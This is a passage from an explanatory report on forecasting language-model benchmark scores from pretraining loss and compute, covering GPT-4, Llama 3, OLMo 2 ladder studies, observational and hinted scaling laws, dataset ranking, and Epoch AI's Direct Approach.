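5. Put the large model's N and D into the loss formula, and put the resulting loss into the accuracy curve.

The accuracy curve is usually a sigmoid, which is S-shaped:

accuracy = c + (m − c) / (1 + exp(k × (L − L₀)))

Here c is the chance level and m is the ceiling. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and k is the steepness of the curve. The curve is S-shaped because weak models guess and strong models already answer nearly every question correctly.

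Predicting scores from loss provides more data to fit. The forecaster can use checkpoints saved during training as well as finished models, because their losses and scores tend to lie on the same curve. A few small runs can therefore supply hundreds of points for the accuracy curve. The forecaster can also add older models if their scores depend on loss in the same way.

### How a small error in the loss grows

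Suppose a benchmark has a chance level of 25%, a ceiling of 100%, a midpoint at a loss of 1.0 nat and a steepness of 10. The table shows the accuracy at several losses and how much higher it would be if the true loss were 0.02 nats lower than the forecast.

| Predicted loss (nats) | Predicted accuracy | Change if the loss is 0.02 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 25.5% | 0.1 points |
| 1.2 | 33.9% | 1.7 points |
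| 1.1 | 45.2% | 3.1 points |
| 1.0 | 62.5% | 3.7 points |
| 0.8 | 91.1% | 1.5 points |
| 0.6 | 98.7% | 0.2 points |

Near the midpoint of the curve, a 2% error in the loss moves the score by nearly 4 points. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the random seed alone can change the loss on general text by 2%. If the task loss varies as much, even a perfect formula could miss the score by nearly 4 points. At either end of the curve, the same error in the loss barely changes the score, so a forecast can look very accurate just because the large model scored near the ceiling.

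The curve can also be wrong. If all the small models have losses of 1.5 nats or more, they score at most 25.5%. On a second benchmark, identical except for a midpoint at 0.9 nats, they would score at most 25.2%. Telling these two scores apart reliably would take about 75,000 questions. But a large model with a loss of 1.0 nat would score 62.5% on the first benchmark and 45.2% on the second. Scores near chance are little help in predicting where the rise will come, so at least some of the models in the fit need to score clearly above chance.

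### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts from much smaller models. For the first, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this fit, without any partial results from the run, to predict the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training text. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

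The other forecast was for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, and used models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI didn't go through the loss on general text. It averaged the logarithm of the pass rate over a group of problems and fitted

−mean(ln pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. The left-hand side behaves much like a task loss, since it is zero when a model solves every problem on every attempt and rises as successes become rarer.

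OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and used the smaller models' results to sort the rest into six groups by difficulty. It registered its predictions before training finished. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and four of the others were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI showed the match in a graph but did not report the size of the errors.

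The hardest problems were left out because the method uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is infinite when the pass rate is zero. Every model in the fit therefore has to solve every problem at least once in a large number of attempts. The method can track an ability that small models already have slightly, but it can't be used to predict when a model will first solve a problem that small models never solve.

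The mean logarithm of the pass rate also doesn't determine the ordinary benchmark score. A model that solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has the same mean logarithm as a model that solves both 30% of the time, but the first model's average pass rate is 50% and the second's is 30%. Grouping problems by difficulty reduces this ambiguity, because pass rates within a group are more alike.

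OpenAI also gave an example of an ability that remained hard to predict. On Hindsight Neglect, the inverse-scaling task about bets, scores fell as models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a further decline instead of an improvement.

### The Llama 3 forecast

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-stage forecast for Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. Meta's researchers trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on compute budgets of up to 10²² operations. They picked the compute-optimal model at each budget and fitted a straight-line relation between training compute and loss on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions.

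For the accuracy curve, they added models from the older Llama 2 family, which had been trained with far more computation and so filled in part of the curve that the small models could not reach. The Llama 2 models had a different tokenizer and a different mixture of training text, either of which can change how loss relates to accuracy, so adding them could have distorted the curve.

Training the large model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 3,800 times as many as the largest of the small runs. Meta reports that the forecast only slightly underestimated the large model's score.

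This is a long extrapolation, but ARC-Challenge is an easy test of it. GPT-4 had already scored 96.3% the year before, so a model of this size was likely to score near the maximum, where a sigmoid is almost flat and errors in the predicted loss barely change the predicted score. We also can't tell from one benchmark how often the method works.

### A ladder of small models

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the method on several benchmarks and reported the error of each stage. They forecast the scores of two models from the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion.

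The team trained a "ladder" of 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The largest of these runs used about 1/80 as much computation as the 7-billion-parameter target and 1/200 as much as the 13-billion one. Both targets were also more heavily overtrained than any model on the ladder, at roughly 570 tokens per parameter for the 7-billion model and 380 for the 13-billion one.

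The team fitted the Chinchilla formula to the task loss, measured in bits per byte. They fitted the accuracy curve to about 1,400 points from checkpoints of the ladder models. They smoothed the results over neighboring checkpoints, discarded the first tenth of each run, and added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy to keep the curve reasonable when the small models did badly.

The first three columns of numbers below are percentages of the true value for the 7-billion-parameter model. The second column shows how far off the accuracy curve would have been if the team had known the true loss.

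| Benchmark | Error in task loss | Accuracy error with the true loss | Final accuracy error | Final error in points, 7B | Final error in points, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 3.1 | 3.5 |
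| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% | 10.4 | 11.1 |

On ARC-Challenge, the formula predicted too high a loss and the accuracy curve gave too low an accuracy for that loss, so the errors added up to a forecast more than 10 points too low. On Social IQa, the final error is smaller than the error of the accuracy curve alone, so the two errors must have partly canceled. An accurate final forecast therefore doesn't prove that both stages were accurate.

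The error in the final forecast also depends on the steepness of the fitted curve. The loss forecast for CommonsenseQA was off by 11.7%, but the final error was only about 3 points because the curve is gentle, with a steepness of 2.2. HellaSwag has the steepest curve, at 12.7, and its forecast succeeded because the loss forecast was off by only 0.3%.

Bhagia and colleagues suggest that noise explains which benchmarks are hard to predict. They measured how much the task loss varied over the last ten saved copies of a ladder model with about a billion parameters. Across ten benchmarks, including two that they had dropped from the main test for being noisy, this variation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the accuracy curve. But that result depends heavily on Winogrande, one of the dropped benchmarks. Without it, the correlation across the other nine is only about 0.33, so noise is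 a useful warning sign but doesn't explain most of the differences in the table.

Scores are noisier on benchmarks with few questions. This may have hurt the forecast for OpenBookQA, which has only 500 questions. But the number of questions can't be the whole explanation, because the forecast was far worse for ARC-Easy than for PIQA, even though ARC-Easy has more questions.

When the team cut the ladder's total computation from 3.2% of the 7-billion-parameter model's to 0.1%, the error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. Adding larger models to the ladder improved the forecasts more than training the small ones for longer. The team also used the full ladder to forecast the scores of a 32-billion-parameter model, whose training took more than 200 times the ladder's total computation. The errors were larger overall, but still within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

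All these scores come from comparing the probabilities of the written-out answers. When the prompt lists the options and the model chooses a letter, small models do no better than chance, so the ladder can't be used to fit the accuracy curve. The team could predict MMLU scores in this format to within half a point, but only by fitting the curve to copies of the target models saved during the first half of training for the 7-billion-parameter model and the first quarter for the 13-billion-parameter one. By then, a developer has already spent much of the money that a forecast is supposed to save.

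The forecasts were also for unfinished models, before OLMo 2's last stage of pretraining on selected text. A late stage like this can change scores a great deal. In Meta's experiments, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 improved by 24% on the GSM8K math problems when its pretraining ended with a small amount of text that included practice problems, while the 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved. Forecasts from a ladder that leaves out the last stage would not include the smaller model's gain.

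A ladder also applies to only one mixture of training text. Ge and colleagues point out that each change to the mixture in principle requires a new set of small models.

### Which loss to put in the middle

Bhagia and colleagues repeated their forecasts with two other losses. One was the ordinary loss on C4, a collection of cleaned web pages. The other was a version of the task loss that also includes the wrong options, because accuracy depends on them too, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues showed. The table gives the errors in points.

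| Loss | MMLU, 7B | ARC-Challenge, 7B | Average of eight benchmarks, 7B | Average of eight benchmarks, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss, right answers only | 0.6 | 10.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Loss on web pages | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Task loss including wrong options | 9.0 | 13.1 | 5.1 | 5.3 |

Including the wrong options in the loss improved the accuracy curve but made the final forecasts worse, because the values of this loss are so close together that small errors matter. On PIQA, which has two options per question, a loss of 0.69 nats corresponds to guessing and a loss of 0.65 to 83% accuracy. For the 13-billion-parameter model, a 0.6% error in the loss became a 2.9% error in accuracy.

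The loss on web pages had the lowest average error, even though it isn't tied to any particular benchmark. A general loss can be a good guide to ability when models learn from the same text, as these did. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend the task loss because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions, and because they expect it to work for a wider range of tasks, including ones that don't resemble web pages. That expectation is reasonable, but their results on eight benchmarks don't establish it.

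Other researchers have tried to design a better measure. Ge and colleagues use a weighted loss to predict scores and report a mean squared error of about 0.001, or a typical error of about 3 points.

Patel and colleagues instead give a model an expert's solution and record how well the model predicts each step. Their measures include how often the expert's next token is among the model's top few guesses and how uncertain the model is at that point. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the earlier ones, so these measures can change while the benchmark score is still at chance.

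Patel's team extrapolated from early in a training run to a point with 18 times as much computation, and forecasts based on their measures had about half the error of forecasts based on loss or computation. A combination of the measures also ranked reasoning models better than loss on web pages did, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 against 0.36. The team had to learn the combination from other benchmarks with known scores, and even a correct ranking doesn't give the models' scores.

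### Why averages are easier to predict

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, forecast average performance across 17 benchmarks as well as performance on individual ones. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text.

Many of these models were overtrained, so the team first rewrote the Chinchilla formula in terms of computation and the number of tokens per parameter, M. If α and β are equal, substituting N = √(C / 6M) and D = √(CM / 6) gives

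L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η)

where η is half of α. For any fixed M, the loss above the floor is a power law in C with the same exponent. Overtraining therefore moves the line on a log-log graph up without changing its slope, and the small runs showed this pattern.

The formula also predicts how much overtraining raises the loss. With an exponent like Chinchilla's and an optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training on 640 tokens per parameter with the same compute budget makes the model 5.7 times smaller and raises the part of the loss above the floor by about 19%.

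Researchers used five small training runs to predict the loss of two much larger ones to within 0.7%. One of the larger runs trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 900 billion tokens, which took more than 300 times as much computation as the five small runs combined. The other trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens.

For the benchmarks, they related the average share of wrong answers to the loss on C4 with an exponential curve:

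error rate = ε − k × exp(−γ × L)

This fit needed one more training run, of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Together, the six runs took about 1/20 of the computation used to train the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The table shows how far the forecasts for that model were from its true error rate, as a percentage of that rate.

| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 benchmarks |
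|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.9% |

The errors for single benchmarks are large. If a model gets 30% of the questions wrong, a relative error of 80% puts the forecast off by 24 percentage points. The near-perfect averages were partly luck, since the same method's forecast of the average for the overtrained 1.4-billion-parameter model was off by 3.6%. That error is still much smaller than most of the errors for single benchmarks.

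One reason is that random errors cancel. If the errors on 17 benchmarks are independent and typically 10 points each, the error of their average is typically 10/√17, or about 2.4 points. The errors cancel less if they tend to be in the same direction, for example because the loss forecast is too high for every benchmark. If the errors on each pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.3, the typical error of the average would be about 5.8 points.

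Averaging several benchmarks also smooths the curve. Suppose there are five like the invented one above, with midpoints at 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 nats. At a loss of 1.0 nat, an error of 0.02 nats changes their average by about 1.5 points, compared with 3.7 for the single benchmark. At 1.5 nats, the average is 29.9%, compared with 25.5% for the single benchmark. Small models therefore show more of the trend, and a forecaster can extend it with more confidence.

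Even so, fitting the accuracy curve required a fairly large model. When Gadre and colleagues left out the 1.4-billion-parameter run, the error of the best forecast in the table rose from 0.05% to 10.6%. Forecasting loss takes much less compute than forecasting benchmark scores, because even very small models show how loss falls.

The choice of benchmarks also made the task easier. The team started with 46 and kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance. This excluded MMLU and other tests on which small models score near chance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found smooth, predictable improvement on only 39% of the full set of 46.

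An average is also less informative than individual scores. If a model's accuracy on one of 17 benchmarks jumps from 25% to 95%, the average rises by only about 4 points. Even an accurate forecast of the average therefore can't tell readers whether a model will acquire a particular ability.

### Forecasts from public models

Researchers without the money to train a ladder of small models can use models that others have already trained. David Owen did this in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), fitting sigmoids that relate training computation directly to scores. According to Ge and colleagues, Owen found that scores on MMLU and BBH were predictable, and that the errors shrank as the fit included more models. Both benchmarks combine many subjects or tasks, so these are again forecasts of averages.

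Public models differ in their training text and methods, so two models with equal computation can have quite different abilities. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, deals with this by replacing computation with a summary of each model's scores on familiar benchmarks:

1. Collect the scores of many models on a set of standard benchmarks. The team used 77 base models from 21 families and eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval.
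2. Use principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing correlated measurements, to reduce each model's scores to three numbers.
3. Fit a sigmoid that predicts the score on a new task from those three numbers.

Three numbers account for about 97% of the variation in the scores, and the first alone accounts for nearly 80%. The first is roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasizes mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming. Within a model family, the first number rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training computation, but the same amount of computation produces different levels of ability in different families.

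Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting the curves to 47 weaker models, none trained with more computation than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and predicting the scores of 30 stronger ones. The tasks were ones that Wei, Tay and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The forecasts were much more accurate than forecasts based on training computation, and they often predicted where scores would rise when the curves were fitted only to models that scored slightly above chance.

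The team published its fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The predictions held up well on the emergent tasks. A test on newer models is stronger evidence than a test on models that already existed, because the team could not have adjusted the curves to fit the new results.

They also predicted how well models would act as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps. Using results from weaker models, they accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on two collections of such tasks and Claude 2's on one of them. Programming ability was the best predictor. But there are only three results, because GPT-4 and Claude 2 were the only models held back for these tests.

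Ruan and colleagues predicted the 405-billion-parameter model's score on Persian questions from its scores on MMLU and other standard benchmarks. Unlike results from a ladder of small models, those scores weren't available until Meta had trained the large model. A developer planning a new model would first have to predict its three summary numbers from the amount of training computation, using earlier models from the same family, and any error in those predictions would carry over to the final forecast. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't apply directly to decisions about pretraining. Its main use is to predict scores on an expensive or unfamiliar test from scores on cheaper ones, or to estimate whether a technique such as step-by-step reasoning will help stronger models more than weaker ones.

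The forecast also depends on the standard benchmark scores being accurate. If a developer's training text contains questions from MMLU, the model's summary numbers will overstate its ability, and so will the forecast for the new task.

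## How often do such forecasts hold?

Published tests of benchmark forecasts use different benchmarks and different definitions of success, so they don't give a general success rate. In the broadest check, only 39% of 46 tasks improved along a simple, regular curve as loss fell. On twelve popular benchmarks, forecasts for somewhat larger models were off by about 2 points on average. On difficult benchmarks where some of the small models scored close to zero, a standard method had a median error of 21 points.

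### Regular trends on 18 of 46 tasks

Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalyzed Gadre and colleagues' results on all 46 tasks, not just the 17 in their average. The tasks included HellaSwag, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and parts of BIG-bench. They counted a task as predictable if its scores closely followed a simple curve, such as the exponential curve that Gadre and colleagues had fitted to their average. Plotting the scores against the exponential term instead of the loss turns this curve into a straight line, which is easy to extend to larger models.

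Eighteen tasks, or 39%, passed. The other 28 fell into five groups:

| Pattern | What happens to the score as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction |
| Noisy | It improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear direction |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat and then rises steeply, in an S-shape |

The paper gives no numerical cutoff for a close fit, so another team might classify some tasks differently.

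The 39% is the share of these tasks that met this criterion, not the chance that a forecast will succeed. Lourie, Hu and Cho checked how well a curve fits existing models, not how far a prediction for a new model misses. On HellaSwag, for example, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama follow the same curve, yet Gadre and colleagues' forecasts for their largest model missed its error rate by 80% and 26%. On the other hand, the breakthrough tasks count as failures here, but a two-stage forecast, which uses an S-shaped curve, could handle them if some of the small models were already past the point where the curve bends.

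The results also depend on which tasks and models were tested. The 46 tasks weren't a random sample of the abilities people want to forecast. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, so some tasks may have shown no trend because they were too hard for every model. Still, irregular trends are common on established benchmarks, so a forecaster can't assume a trend will be regular.

### The same task can show different trends

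A forecaster has to choose the text on which to measure loss, and this choice can change which training text looks better. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, first using the loss on C4 and then the loss on code in 100 programming languages:

| Benchmark | Which models score higher at the same loss on C4? | Which models score higher at the same loss on code? |
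|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Neither | Those trained on C4 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | Those trained on RedPajama | Those trained on C4 |

Both columns use the same models and benchmark scores, and only the loss differs. The change probably occurs because RedPajama contains much more code than C4. A model trained on C4 predicts code badly for its level of general ability, which moves its curve sideways.

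The details of the test can matter as much. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared results from Gadre and colleagues with those from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) on ten tasks that both had used, plotting scores against loss on C4. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in Gadre's results but improved smoothly in *DataDecide*'s. Gadre's version had fewer answer options, and the two teams used different prompts and model designs, so the cause is unclear.

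BoolQ showed the opposite pattern, with a trend in Gadre's results but none in the other set, because the second set of models covered too narrow a range of losses for a trend to show. Lourie, Hu and Cho left a tenth task, Social IQa, out of their analysis because the software used for at least some of Gadre's results had wrong answers in its key. An irregular curve can therefore be caused by the test rather than the models.

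### Predicting accuracy directly from computation

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They skip the loss and fit accuracy directly to training computation:

−ln Q = A / C^α

A and α are constants for each benchmark. Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's programming scores looks similar, but it averages the logarithms of the pass rates on separate problems. Krajewski's formula uses the logarithm of the overall score, so it still works if the small models never solve some of the problems.

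This formula produces an S-shaped curve. If α is 0.2 and Q starts at 2%, successive tenfold increases in computation raise Q to about 8%, 21%, 37%, 54%, 68% and 78%.

The Apple team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. For the main test, they used 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The table shows the average errors for nine of the twelve benchmarks.

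| Benchmark | Error in points | Error relative to the true score |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.7 | 1.3% |
| PIQA | 1.5 | 1.9% |
| LBPP (programming) | 1.5 | 13.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.7 | 5.1% |
| ARC-Easy | 1.9 | 2.4% |
| TriviaQA | 2.6 | 6.2% |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 3.7% |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 5.6 | 9.7% |
| Average of all twelve | 2.0 | 4.7% |

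When Krajewski and colleagues compared methods, the direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-stage method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the larger misses to errors that build up over the two stages. On ARC-Challenge, a two-stage curve fitted the smaller models better than one of the direct formulas did, but predicted the larger models worse. This is another reason not to judge a forecasting method by how well it fits existing results.

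The evidence for this particular formula is weaker than the evidence for predicting benchmark scores directly, without using the loss. A more flexible direct formula, with extra constants that let the curve bend, had an average error of 2.5 points and did better on six of the twelve benchmarks.

These results are compatible with the 39% figure because Krajewski and colleagues tested a small set of popular benchmarks, used larger models and predicted only a short distance ahead. They also warn that composite tasks, such as those in BIG-bench, can still change in steps or get worse with scale.

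They went on to vary the ratio of tokens to parameters, using a version of the Chinchilla formula without a floor:

−ln Q = A / N^α + B / D^β

This formula missed by an average of 1.8 points on held-out runs, which had either more computation or the highest ratio, 160 tokens per parameter. Because the formula leaves out the floor, it implies that a large enough model could get every question right, which is impossible if the answer key has mistakes. The team offers another version with a lower ceiling for such benchmarks.

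### When small models score near zero

Forecasts are much worse when the small models can barely do the task. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) measured this on GSM8K, AIME (competition mathematics) and Humanity's Last Exam. They fitted an ordinary S-shaped curve to the smaller models' scores in a family and used it to predict the largest model's score, with a median error of 21 points.

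In the worst case, a curve fitted to the AIME scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted a score of nearly 100% for a 32-billion-parameter one, which actually scored 12%. The two smallest models both scored near zero, so their results hardly constrained the curve.

The team solves this by making the benchmark easier with hints. Some hints put the first part of a worked solution in the prompt, and others show the whole solution with some words hidden. Weak models then score above zero. Without hints, the Delphi models' scores on GSM8K stayed near zero up to about 10²² training operations. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%.

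The team fits one S-shaped curve to the scores at all hint levels. The input to the curve is

β₁ × log₁₀ C + β₂ × H + β₃

where H is the size of the hint and the β's are fitted constants. Within this formula, a bigger hint has the same effect as a certain amount of extra computation. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

Hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The best results for Delphi came from a third kind of hint, in which a stronger model, given the solution, influences the choice of each token. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, the team predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³ to within 3 points. The true score was 25.9%. The ordinary forecast was 13 points too low, and including models trained with up to 10²² operations in the fit reduced that error only to 12 points.

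Van Adrichem and colleagues left out cases in which all models scored zero or all scored above zero. The 21 points therefore apply to difficult cases, not to benchmark forecasts in general. Their method also requires a correct worked solution to every problem. Of their five model families, only Delphi was designed for studying scaling with a single recipe.

### Predicting the rest of a training run

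A developer who has already started a large run can use its early scores to predict later ones. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on the score histories of other models. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted later scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 points.

The usual S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy was off by 3.6 points, even though it used the later models' actual losses. Its error on MMLU was also 3.6 points, barely better than the 3.9 points from always guessing the earlier models' average score. The curve's errors were about four times as large for model families with different training text and designs as for new runs of familiar models.

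Hu and colleagues also tested a version of their network that used the early scores but no losses. It beat the S-shaped curve on nine of the ten main benchmarks. So a run's own early scores can be more useful than its exact average loss, at least when the relation between loss and accuracy has to be estimated from other models.

Forecasts from early in a run can also use Patel and colleagues' measures of how well a model follows an expert's solution. Over ten benchmarks, using these measures instead of loss cut the average error from 5.9 points to 2.4, but the results varied a lot. The error fell from 9.4 points to 0.3 on HellaSwag but rose from 0.1 to 4.9 on ARC-Easy. Their method was the most accurate on five of the ten benchmarks. The test used only one run, of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3, and one final score per benchmark, so some of these differences may be luck. It also doesn't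 show that the same curves would hold for models of different sizes.

### Choosing between training datasets

Developers often only need to know which of two datasets will produce the better model. This is easier than predicting a score, because the ranking is still right even if every forecast is 5 points too high.

Magnusson and colleagues tested this by training 1,050 models: 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets with three random seeds. They ranked the datasets by the benchmark scores of the 150-million-parameter models. For about 80% of the 300 pairs of datasets, the one that scored higher at this size also scored higher at 1 billion parameters. Guessing would be right for 50% of pairs.

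The team also tried eight ways of extending a scaling law from several small model sizes. For the same amount of computation, none gave better decisions than ranking models of one size. Unlike a ranking at one size, a scaling law can in principle predict that one dataset will overtake another as models grow, but the extra errors from fitting and extending the curves seem to have canceled that advantage.

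Forecasts are much more reliable on some benchmarks than on others. On ARC-Easy, small models ranked datasets well using about 1/100,000 of the large models' computation. On BoolQ, the only models that ranked datasets clearly better than guessing were partly trained copies of the large models.

Replacing the small models' accuracy with the probability they gave to the correct answer often helped. On two programming benchmarks, this raised the share of correct decisions from about chance to 80%, but it didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks. Measures that also included the wrong options were usually no better at small sizes.

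Patel and colleagues got more than 85% of the pairs right with models of about 4 million parameters. Ranking by benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times as much computation to match that accuracy. But the team reported the best of 80 measures after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose a measure in advance might do worse.

Training settings can also distort how small runs rank datasets. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* points out that developers tune the settings of a full-scale run to its dataset, while small comparisons usually use the same settings for every dataset. Lowering the learning rate in the small runs made their rankings of 23 datasets match those from large, fully tuned runs much more closely.

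### How small can the models be?

The settings matter for predicting loss as well, which is the first stage of a two-stage forecast. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws for loss to models with only 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. The result depended mostly on how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size:

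| Combinations tried at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 or 16 | No usable law |
| 64 | A visible law that predicted larger models poorly |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Small models need this much tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 8% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. The search is feasible because one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

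Even well-tuned small models can't support a very long forecast. The laws worked for models about ten times larger, but when the team fitted them to separate samples of 128 runs, the predictions diverged at larger sizes. The samples gave very different estimates of the irreducible loss, which makes up a larger share of the total as the rest of the loss shrinks.

This uncertainty can change a design decision. The team compared two places to put a Transformer's normalization layers, which keep its internal numbers in a stable range. The placement that is now standard did better at every size where the fitted laws were reliable. The curves implied that the older placement would eventually overtake it if each design had its own irreducible loss, but not if both had the same one.

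Lourie, Cho and colleagues recommend their method for comparing model designs trained on the same text, not for comparing datasets, because it uses loss as a stand-in for ability. Magnusson and colleagues could compare datasets because they used the benchmarks directly.

### What successful forecasts have in common

Forecasts are most accurate when the training recipe stays the same. When Krajewski and colleagues repeated their experiment using only C4 as training text, their formula still fitted eight benchmarks well. But the models did no better than chance on mathematics and programming, so curves fitted to models trained on the original mixture would have been badly wrong there. The test also has to stay the same, including the prompt and the number of answer options.

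Successful forecasts also start from models that can already do part of the task. Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. Their forecasts became reliable only once the runs in the fit reached an amount of computation that differed between benchmarks. Hints and finer measures can lower this threshold, but they require correct answers or worked solutions.

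Repeated runs improve forecasts because a single run's score can be high or low by chance. When van Adrichem and colleagues used one random seed per compute budget for Delphi instead of up to three, the average error of their forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Magnusson and colleagues found that changing only the seed could move a billion-parameter model's score by about 2 points on most tasks.

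The effect of forecasting further ahead is harder to judge, because no study has varied the distance alone across many benchmarks. On ARC-Easy, Krajewski and colleagues missed by 1.9 points when forecasting at most 6.7 times ahead in computation. Bhagia and colleagues missed by 8 and 10 points when the target models used about 80 and 200 times as much computation as the largest of their small models. The two teams used different methods and training text, so distance may explain only part of the gap.

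Lourie, Hu and Cho advise researchers to check for a regular trend in each new setting. Before forecasting a much larger model's score, researchers can fit the trend without the largest of the small models and predict that model's score, which takes little compute. If this prediction fails, the forecast for the much larger model deserves little trust. Even a successful prediction tests the method only over a short range.

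## Does pretraining loss track the abilities of frontier models?

Pretraining loss is only a partial guide to the abilities of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Among models with similar post-training, those with lower loss tend to be more capable. But OpenAI's models improved enormously between 2023 and 2025, mostly because of reinforcement learning, while their pretraining loss hardly changed. In 2026 their loss began to fall much faster, yet their overall benchmark scores kept rising at about the same pace as before.

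### An early attempt to read ability from loss

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, a way to forecast AI's abilities from the loss alone, without benchmarks. Epoch AI uses it to put a limit on the computation needed to train a "transformative" model, meaning one with dramatic effects on science and the economy.

The method treats successful imitation as proof of ability. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) gives the example of a software project: if nobody can tell whether an expert programmer or an AI wrote it, the AI can evidently program. An AI could also fail this test and still program well, because its style might give it away.

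*A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* connects imitation to loss by splitting the loss into two parts:

loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence

The entropy is the unpredictability of the text. The KL divergence is the extra loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. The Chinchilla formula has the same structure, so its irreducible loss E can represent the entropy, and the loss above E can represent the KL divergence.

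That second quantity, R, determines how much text it takes to expose the model:

1. A judge reads a passage that is equally likely to come from the real source or from the model. An ideal judge knows the exact probability that each of them would give to every token.
2. After each token, the judge updates the odds by comparing the two probabilities.
3. If the passage is real, the logarithm of the odds in favor of the real source grows by R nats per token on average.
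4. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 therefore takes about ln(100)/R tokens, or 4.6/R.

| Loss above the floor (nats) | Tokens an ideal judge needs |
|---|---|
| 0.25 (about Chinchilla's, by the original formula) | 18 |
| 0.10 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 460 |
| 0.001 | 4,600 |

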